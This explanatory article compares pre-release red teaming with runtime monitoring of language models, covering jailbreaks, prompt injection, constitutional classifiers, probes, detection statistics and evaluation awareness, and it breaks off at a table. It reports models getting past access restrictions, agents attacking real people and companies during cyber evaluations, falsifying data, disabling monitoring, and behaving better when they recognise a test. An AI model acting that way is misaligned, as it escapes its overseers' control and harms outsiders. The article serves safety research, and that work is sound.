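# Runtime monitoring versus red teaming for language models whose attacks cannot be listed

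## What red teaming and runtime monitoring are

Red teaming and runtime monitoring are two ways of guarding a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers text with text) against misuse and failure. Red teaming is attacking a system, usually before release, to find its failures. A runtime monitor is a system that examines a model's inputs, outputs, internal signals or actions while the model is in use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do both. People can disagree about how much weight each deserves, mostly because nobody can list every input that might lead a model to do harm.

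### Why nobody can list the inputs

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts a message into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words.

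Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from very small symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new one. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains that the byte-level version starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, so every string has an encoding. A language model with a byte-level vocabulary therefore has no malformed inputs, unlike a web form, which can refuse a date with letters in it. The model accepts misspellings, invented words, computer code and three languages in one sentence.

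The number of possible inputs is then a matter of multiplication. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is low by current standards: OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088, and the smallest of the three vocabularies in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) has 130,560. A prompt of 100 tokens has 100 positions, and any of the 100,000 tokens can fill each one. The number of possible prompts is

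100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

If testers tried a million of the possible 100-token strings, they would cover one part in 10⁴⁹⁴. A million tries would be a serious effort. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four rounds of red teaming at Anthropic that total about 1.7 million queries. A string of 100 tokens is only a paragraph long. At 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, there are 10¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible strings.

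These numbers rule out exhaustive testing. Nearly all of the sequences are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain. Testing can still be useful because prompts resemble one another. A tokenizer may give "red" and "Red" different numbers, as OpenAI notes, so two prompts that differ in one capital letter count as two inputs, but a tester who has tried one will usually learn little from the other. Testers hope to cover kinds of attack rather than individual prompts, though nobody knows how many kinds there are.

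### Where the harm comes from

The most familiar source of harm is a user who misuses the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Developers worry about these most because a user who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

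In other cases the user is innocent, and a third party has planted instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. This is usually called prompt injection. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a page of product reviews in which someone has hidden an instruction to pay the page's creator.

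Sometimes there is no attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that was told to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results there. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this sort of behaviour.

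Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats misuse, prompt injection and misaligned behaviour in separate parts. The separation is useful in practice because the three leave evidence in different places. A user's intent to misuse the model may show in the current message or in weeks of earlier ones. In a prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in a document and the user's record is clean. A model that misbehaves unprompted may do so after an ordinary request, so even a complete list of attacks would not help, and only the model's output, internal signals or actions can reveal the problem.

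### What a red team does and delivers

The term "red teaming" comes from elsewhere in security, and AI developers use it rather narrowly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that they have focused on attacks through prompts, which some experts consider closer to stress testing than to traditional red teaming. Red teamers may be subject-matter experts or crowdworkers, and language models now do some of the work too. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), their brief can be as broad as finding any harmful behaviour or as narrow as one national-security risk. Some developers continue after release with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report failures.

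In red teaming, the attacker picks a goal, sends a prompt, looks at the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer at OpenAI, follows the same steps, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Cunningham and colleagues measured this by asking red-teamers for one strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in the final version of the system, after about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

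A red team delivers the attacks that worked, with transcripts, and a record of the effort that produced nothing, and both need interpretation. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Claude Fable 5.1, found no universal jailbreak, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was work its policy permits and that six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got an exploit only with the help of a second, weaker model. Whether those four are failures of Fable 5.1 depends on what one thinks its safeguards are meant to do.

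Red teaming is even harder to interpret when it finds nothing. Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

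The monitors were switched on in all of these exercises. Red teams often attack the monitor along with the model, which makes red teaming and runtime monitoring harder to compare.

### Where a monitor sits and what an alarm sets off

An input monitor examines the prompt before the model answers, and an output monitor examines the answer. Some answers look harmless until one knows the question, so Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that examines the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches while the model is still producing it.

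A monitor can also be a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The model has to compute these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for running a small separate model.

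Monitors can also examine the actions of agents, which are models that run commands, browse or send email on a user's behalf. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system that follows an agent's stream of actions and can block or roll them back. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging what the agent passes to each tool and watching for unusual changes in how often it calls them. Checking actions one at a time may not be enough, though. OpenAI found that every step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, and its newer monitor reviews the whole run.

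The broadest runtime monitoring covers an account's history. One refused request means little, but Zhang and colleagues treat repeated attempts to get around refusals as a sign of misuse.

Some monitors block at once and others flag for later review. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both classifiers that stop a response during the conversation and retrospective analysis of patterns of misuse. A block needn't end the conversation. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. A blocking monitor has to act quickly on partial evidence, whereas a reviewer has more time and the whole record, though the harm may already have happened.

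Developers also chain monitors together. In a month-long trial on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues used a probe that sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that takes more compute. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

### Three kinds of detector

Wherever it sits, a monitor needs something to compare traffic with, and someone has to supply that in advance.

Signature-based detection flags whatever matches a description of a known attack. For example, a filter can search prompts for suspicious phrases, which is one of the checks that Zhang and colleagues propose. This kind of detection misses an attack that nobody has described, unless the attack happens to resemble one already described.

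Anomaly-based detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. The term comes from intrusion detection, the older practice of watching computer networks for break-ins. For language models, Zhang and colleagues suggest turning each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how far it lies from past harmless queries. This requires no knowledge of attacks, but it does require attacks to look unusual and ordinary use to look reasonably uniform.

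A harm classifier is a model that has learned to recognise prohibited content or actions, whatever attack produced them. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about weapons-related content. When Anthropic wanted its biology classifier to block fewer innocent questions, it changed the constitution, prepared matching training data, and retrained the classifier.

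In practice, the last kind does not fit its definition exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* reports that the company added the types of jailbreak it was most concerned about, along with attacks from automated red-teamers, to its cybersecurity classifier's training data. Such a classifier has learned something about known attacks as well as about harm, and its performance on unknown attacks has to be measured by experiment.

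People use "behavioural monitoring" for both anomaly detection and harm classification, which causes a lot of confusion. If a historian pastes in a page of medieval Latin, an anomaly detector may well flag it because it is unusual, but a harm classifier should not, because it is harmless. A harm classifier has a better chance of catching a politely worded question about making a nerve agent, which may look much like thousands of ordinary chemistry questions. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models belongs with the harm classifiers because it looks for signs that a model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, not just for unusual behaviour. Behavioural monitoring could therefore protect better than red teaming against unlisted attacks with one kind of detector but not the other.

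### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each item a score. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Here is an invented example with 1,000 messages, 20 of them attacks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from it:

- The detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
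- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is really an attack: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

This detector catches nine in ten attacks and wrongly flags one in twenty harmless messages. Because harmless messages outnumber attacks 49 to 1, almost three quarters of its alarms are false. Precision gets worse as attacks get rarer.

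Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent people. Anthropic accepted this trade-off with Fable 5, setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, and called this extra range of blocked requests a "safety margin". For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the share of flagged items at 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then measured how many attacks got through.

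The 0.05% from the live trial is the share of all traffic that the system flagged. The corresponding share in the table is 6.7%. This share is close to the false-positive rate only when attacks are very rare. Detection rates are harder to measure, because computing one requires knowing how many attacks there were, and a missed attack raises no alarm. Testers therefore supply the attacks themselves, so the rate covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

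### Four positions

Advocates of testing first argue that a failure found before release can be repaired before it hurts anyone, which is the purpose of the automated attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Zhang and colleagues prioritise monitoring during use because they think no application will ever be free of defects and operators should expect attacks and be ready to notice them. Sceptics reply that network security tried long ago to catch unknown attacks by looking for unusual behaviour, and that its trouble with false alarms and evasion should temper hopes for doing the same with language models. Others argue that each method should improve the other. OpenAI, for example, turned failures it had seen in use into new tests and replayed some of the same situations to check its new monitor.

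## The case for testing before release

Advocates of testing before release argue first that some harms cannot be undone. If a model gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer can close the account and repair the model but cannot take the instructions back. A monitor that misses the first such answer can at best help prevent later ones.

This argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can disable its monitors, and that the developer cannot patch a jailbreak after release. The developer therefore has to find out whatever it wants to know about the model before publishing it.

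A developer that finds a problem before release also has more ways to respond. It can retrain the model, add safeguards or wait. OpenAI did all three with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Outside testers can also help with repairs. UK AISI red-teamed the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, found dozens of vulnerabilities and helped to fix them.

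Someone also has to decide whether to release the model, and at that point there is little or no public use to monitor. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence behind the industry's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, which covers an earlier model, lists a full suite of safety evaluations, red teaming aimed at cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

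Finally, testing places almost no burden on ordinary users. False alarms don't interrupt their work, and their messages don't need to pass through a classifier. But tests of agents can hurt outsiders. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, before resuming, restricted internet access and began monitoring the tests in real time. OpenAI's agents also compromised another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Testing dangerous agents safely seems to require runtime monitoring as well.

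### How testers work and what they report

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a case in which UK AISI's red team, led by Xander Davies, asked a model about a lethal mixture. The model declined, so the team used its own software to send thousands more prompts and eventually got a recipe. In the best case, the developer then reproduces the attack, changes the safeguards and lets the testers try again.

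Developers can also train the model on the attacks from automated red teaming. This makes the model harder to break, but it may learn to resist only the attacker that produced them. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In other tests, attackers adjusted their strategy over several turns. If an attacker was allowed 50 attempts, for example, the model passed only if it withstood all 50. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks to check that its fixes still work.

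The simplest result to report is the share of attacks that succeed. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, 8.5% of attacks got past Astra's refusals, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For prompt injections, the failure rate fell from about 3.8% to 0.2%. These prompts are deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can be likely to succeed at least once. If every attempt had an independent 2-in-1,000 chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a chance of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore also report how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan estimated that prompt injections would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for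 Sol.

UK AISI reports that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. The most recent exact figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent relays OpenAI's statement that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

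Testers can also measure the difficulty of an attack in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

These measurements are the best evidence for testing before release, but they also show its main weakness. Safeguards improve when developers work on them, and testing has made attacks harder, but it has not made them impossible. UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to the effort spent on building and testing defences. The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time needed for a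 jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. By the time of its trends report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 200,000 attempts, about as many as in the final round that Cunningham and colleagues described, and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5%:

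(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 200,000, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/200,000, or 15 in a million. If the public then makes 10 million similar attempts, the bound still allows about 150 successes. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test cannot show that. The testers would need 30 million attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1 in 10 million.

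Even the figure of 150 holds only if later attempts resemble the test, and they might not. Attackers have no reason to draw their inputs at random from the testers' pool, and they will look for whatever the testers left out. Attackers can also learn from a refusal what to change, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first, whereas the formula uses the same p for every attempt.

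The largest source of error in the calculation is that attackers share jailbreaks. UK AISI's 10-minute result came from a vulnerability that was already public, so the testers only had to find and apply it. If one person discovers a universal jailbreak and posts it online, and 1,000 people each use it for ten requests, that discovery produces up to 10,000 harmful answers. Nobody could have predicted them by counting independent attempts.

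The calculation undervalues red teams in one respect. Their members are more skilled than most users and can also adapt, so 200,000 expert attempts should reveal more than 200,000 random ones. This is a good reason to value a clean result from a strong team, but it doesn't give a new bound, because nobody has a formula for converting expert hours into the expected number of successful attacks by the public.

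A model's behavior can change with the scenario even when there is no attacker. OpenAI planted "honeypots", which are tempting targets outside the assigned task, in some very hard cybersecurity problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI cautions that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks. UK AISI built a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its actions included writing malicious code for a simulated open-source project.

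### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three counts every failed attack equally. Defenders of testing can reply that some failed attacks come closer to succeeding than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this information to predict model failures that had not yet happened.

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may work on the five-hundredth try. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability". They estimate it for each prompt in a small test, then look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a regular pattern. For an elicitation probability q, they define a score ψ = −log(−log q). If S(ψ) is the share of prompts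 that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line rule, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts again multiplies the exponent by two thirds, giving about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore work about once in 60 tries, even though the worst in the test of 1,000 worked only once in 10⁴.

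Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. Forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the misses must have been large. The method gave too low a probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

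A smaller experiment checked whole answers for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of its tries.

This improves on counting successful attacks, because a developer can forecast failures from a test that had none. But the method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may. Their largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. The forecast also doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

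Later work tries to make the test prompts more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. OpenAI has used the results in decisions about deployment.

To test Astra, the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor graded what the model did. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval, against 73 for Sol. Neither received a flag at the highest level of severity. By the rule of three, misbehaviour at that level could still occur in up to about 55 of every million tasks like these, even if the monitor misses nothing. The staff were doing their jobs, so the exercise provides evidence about the model's unprompted misbehaviour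 but very little about how it would respond to determined attackers.

### When the model recognises the test

The case for testing before release assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Many models can now distinguish the two, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given a random prompt of each kind, the best probe for every model gave the test prompt the higher score more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples,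 and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt announced a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

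*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* includes a speaker's description of stronger causal evidence from Anthropic's work on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions. The models may have been responding to what they guessed the testers wanted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition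 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. UK AISI doesn't know which of Astra's simulated attacks happened for the second reason, since the model often considered that its surroundings might be fake. Testers could correct for the error if it always had the same direction and size, but at present they often know neither.

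These doubts already limit what evaluators will conclude. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Despite this much lower rate, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

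More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and OpenAI's replayed tasks are a partial success. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Astra still had an advantage over Sol after runs in which either model voiced this suspicion were excluded, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even checking whether a measure of test recognition works requires data from deployment. If that is right, developers cannot validate their tests without monitoring models in use.

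Evaluation awareness does much less harm to searches for jailbreaks than to tests of whether a model will misbehave unprompted. A red-teamer and a criminal can send exactly the same prompt, so a jailbreak found before release is worth fixing whether or not the model detected the test. In a test for unprompted misbehavior, the reassuring result is a low rate, and the rate may be low because the model detected the test.

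## The case for monitoring behaviour in use

A monitor examines what a model does in use, which testers have to infer. It also receives the prompts that criminals actually send, including new attacks that red-teamers did not imagine.

Access to prompts helps a monitor only if it can detect the danger in them. Advocates of monitoring argue that there are only a few harms worth blocking, even though the possible attacks are endless.

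### Fewer harms than attacks

A developer may be able to list what it wants to prevent even if it cannot list the attacks. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers has nine entries, including ransomware and the sabotage of power and water systems. People can disguise a request for ransomware in countless ways, but the attack succeeds only if the answer contains working ransomware in some form. A classifier that recognises ransomware could therefore catch these requests even when the disguise is new.

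The short list is a little misleading because the hard cases are on a different list. Anthropic classes activities such as writing exploits and breaking into systems as "high-risk dual use", since security professionals do them every day with their clients' permission. A classifier can recognise an exploit, but the text often doesn't show whether the person asking has permission to use it. Anthropic blocks this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify trusted users. The argument works better for nerve agents, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to make them.

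Advocates can add that serious harm often takes more than one answer, so a monitor gets several chances to stop it. In a simple model from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), someone who wants a weapon needs help with a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. On these assumptions, even a monitor that misses many harmful answers could prevent a lot of harm. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a jailbreak that works on the first step may well work on the other nine. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks.

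Developers can also update a monitor without retraining the model it guards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms. This advantage is smaller for probes. A probe takes one model's activations as input, so each new model needs a new probe, even if the training data stay the same.

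### Who makes the case, and what they sell

Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring in principle. Anthropic uses it on a large scale, but also red-teams its models and doesn't propose monitoring as a replacement.

Many who make this case have something to gain from it. Companies that sell monitoring software benefit when customers believe that testing is never enough, just as companies that sell red teaming benefit from the opposite belief. AI developers also benefit, because a monitor can let them sell a model they would otherwise hold back. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version of such a model less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5's general release would have come weeks or months later without a very broad biology classifier.

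These are reasons to look closely at the evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. The worked example is Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that Cunningham and colleagues, all of whom work at Anthropic, described in January 2026.

### Training data from written rules

The system's training method comes from Sharma and colleagues, who began with two lists of rules. One described harmful content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and the other described harmless content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the second list, a classifier could easily learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

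A language model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for every category on both lists. Another model removed any refusals from the answers. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known kinds of jailbreak. Finally, an automated red-teamer used descriptions of known jailbreaks to produce new ones.

About 183 active participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first version of Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made them almost unusable. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless content and adjusted the thresholds. The resulting version for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked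 over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% blocked by the model's own refusals.

Another of their experiments compared repairing the model with monitoring it. They ran a tenth of the queries from the bounty programme against the same model with different protections. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time with no safety training and 14% after safety training. Adding a classifier on the inputs reduced the rate to 2%, and using classifiers on both inputs and outputs reduced it to 0.5%.

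The classifiers clearly provided most of the protection here. The exact ratio probably doesn't apply in other settings, because the participants wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers and often changed the question so much that even the unprotected model gave little harmful detail. Safety training has also improved since, as OpenAI's results for Astra suggest.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

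This first generation used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Anthropic's red-teamers later found attacks on it that looked harmful only when the prompt and answer were read together.

Such attacks make a model's answers worse, because it has to work in a roundabout way. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks is worrying, because somebody may find another that does even less damage to the answers.

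The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the input and output together. It was the existing input classifier, run on the whole exchange without any special training. It used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

To reduce computation, developers screen everything with a lightweight classifier and pass whatever looks suspicious to a more computationally intensive one, which decides. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a customer to a manager. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing time and the user never notices, so the first stage can raise many of them.

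### How the probe works

In the final system, the first stage is a probe. As the model processes token number t, the probe takes the activations from all of the model's layers, which form a long list of numbers ψₜ, and computes a weighted sum:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b.

Training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher zₜ means the exchange looks more harmful, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability.

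A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, which would be enough to interrupt an innocent answer. During training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last M scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/M.

Cunningham and colleagues used M = 16, so the average is usually high only when several suspicious tokens occur close together. In use, they replaced this average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which is easier to compute because the system stores only one number.

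The training labels cause a subtler difficulty. Each label says whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly rating those paragraphs as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

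loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for a wrong prediction. If the probe gives a probability p of harm, the penalty is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and they set it to 1.

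Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2. The predicted probabilities of harm are then about 2%, 2% and 88%, which are good predictions if the exchange becomes harmful only at the end. But the three penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.13, so a plain average would give a loss of 2.72, nearly all of it from the first two positions, where the low predictions were correct. Weighting the penalties by about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995 reduces the loss to 0.15.

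If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm. The plain average would be 0.72, but the weighted loss is 2.12. The weighting deliberately makes the penalty for one mistake in three severe, because in use a single alarm is enough to cut off the rest of an answer.

Both changes helped. The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

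### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, also built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, for example, the final score is 0.75. The combination works better than either detector alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two language models trained on the same data agreed more closely, so combining them helped less.

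The month-long trial was a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the system scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the second classifier would have led to a refusal.

### What the red team found

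Red-teamers attacked four versions of the system. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that worked on at least six of the eight questions) in each version. Compute is shown relative to the first version.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
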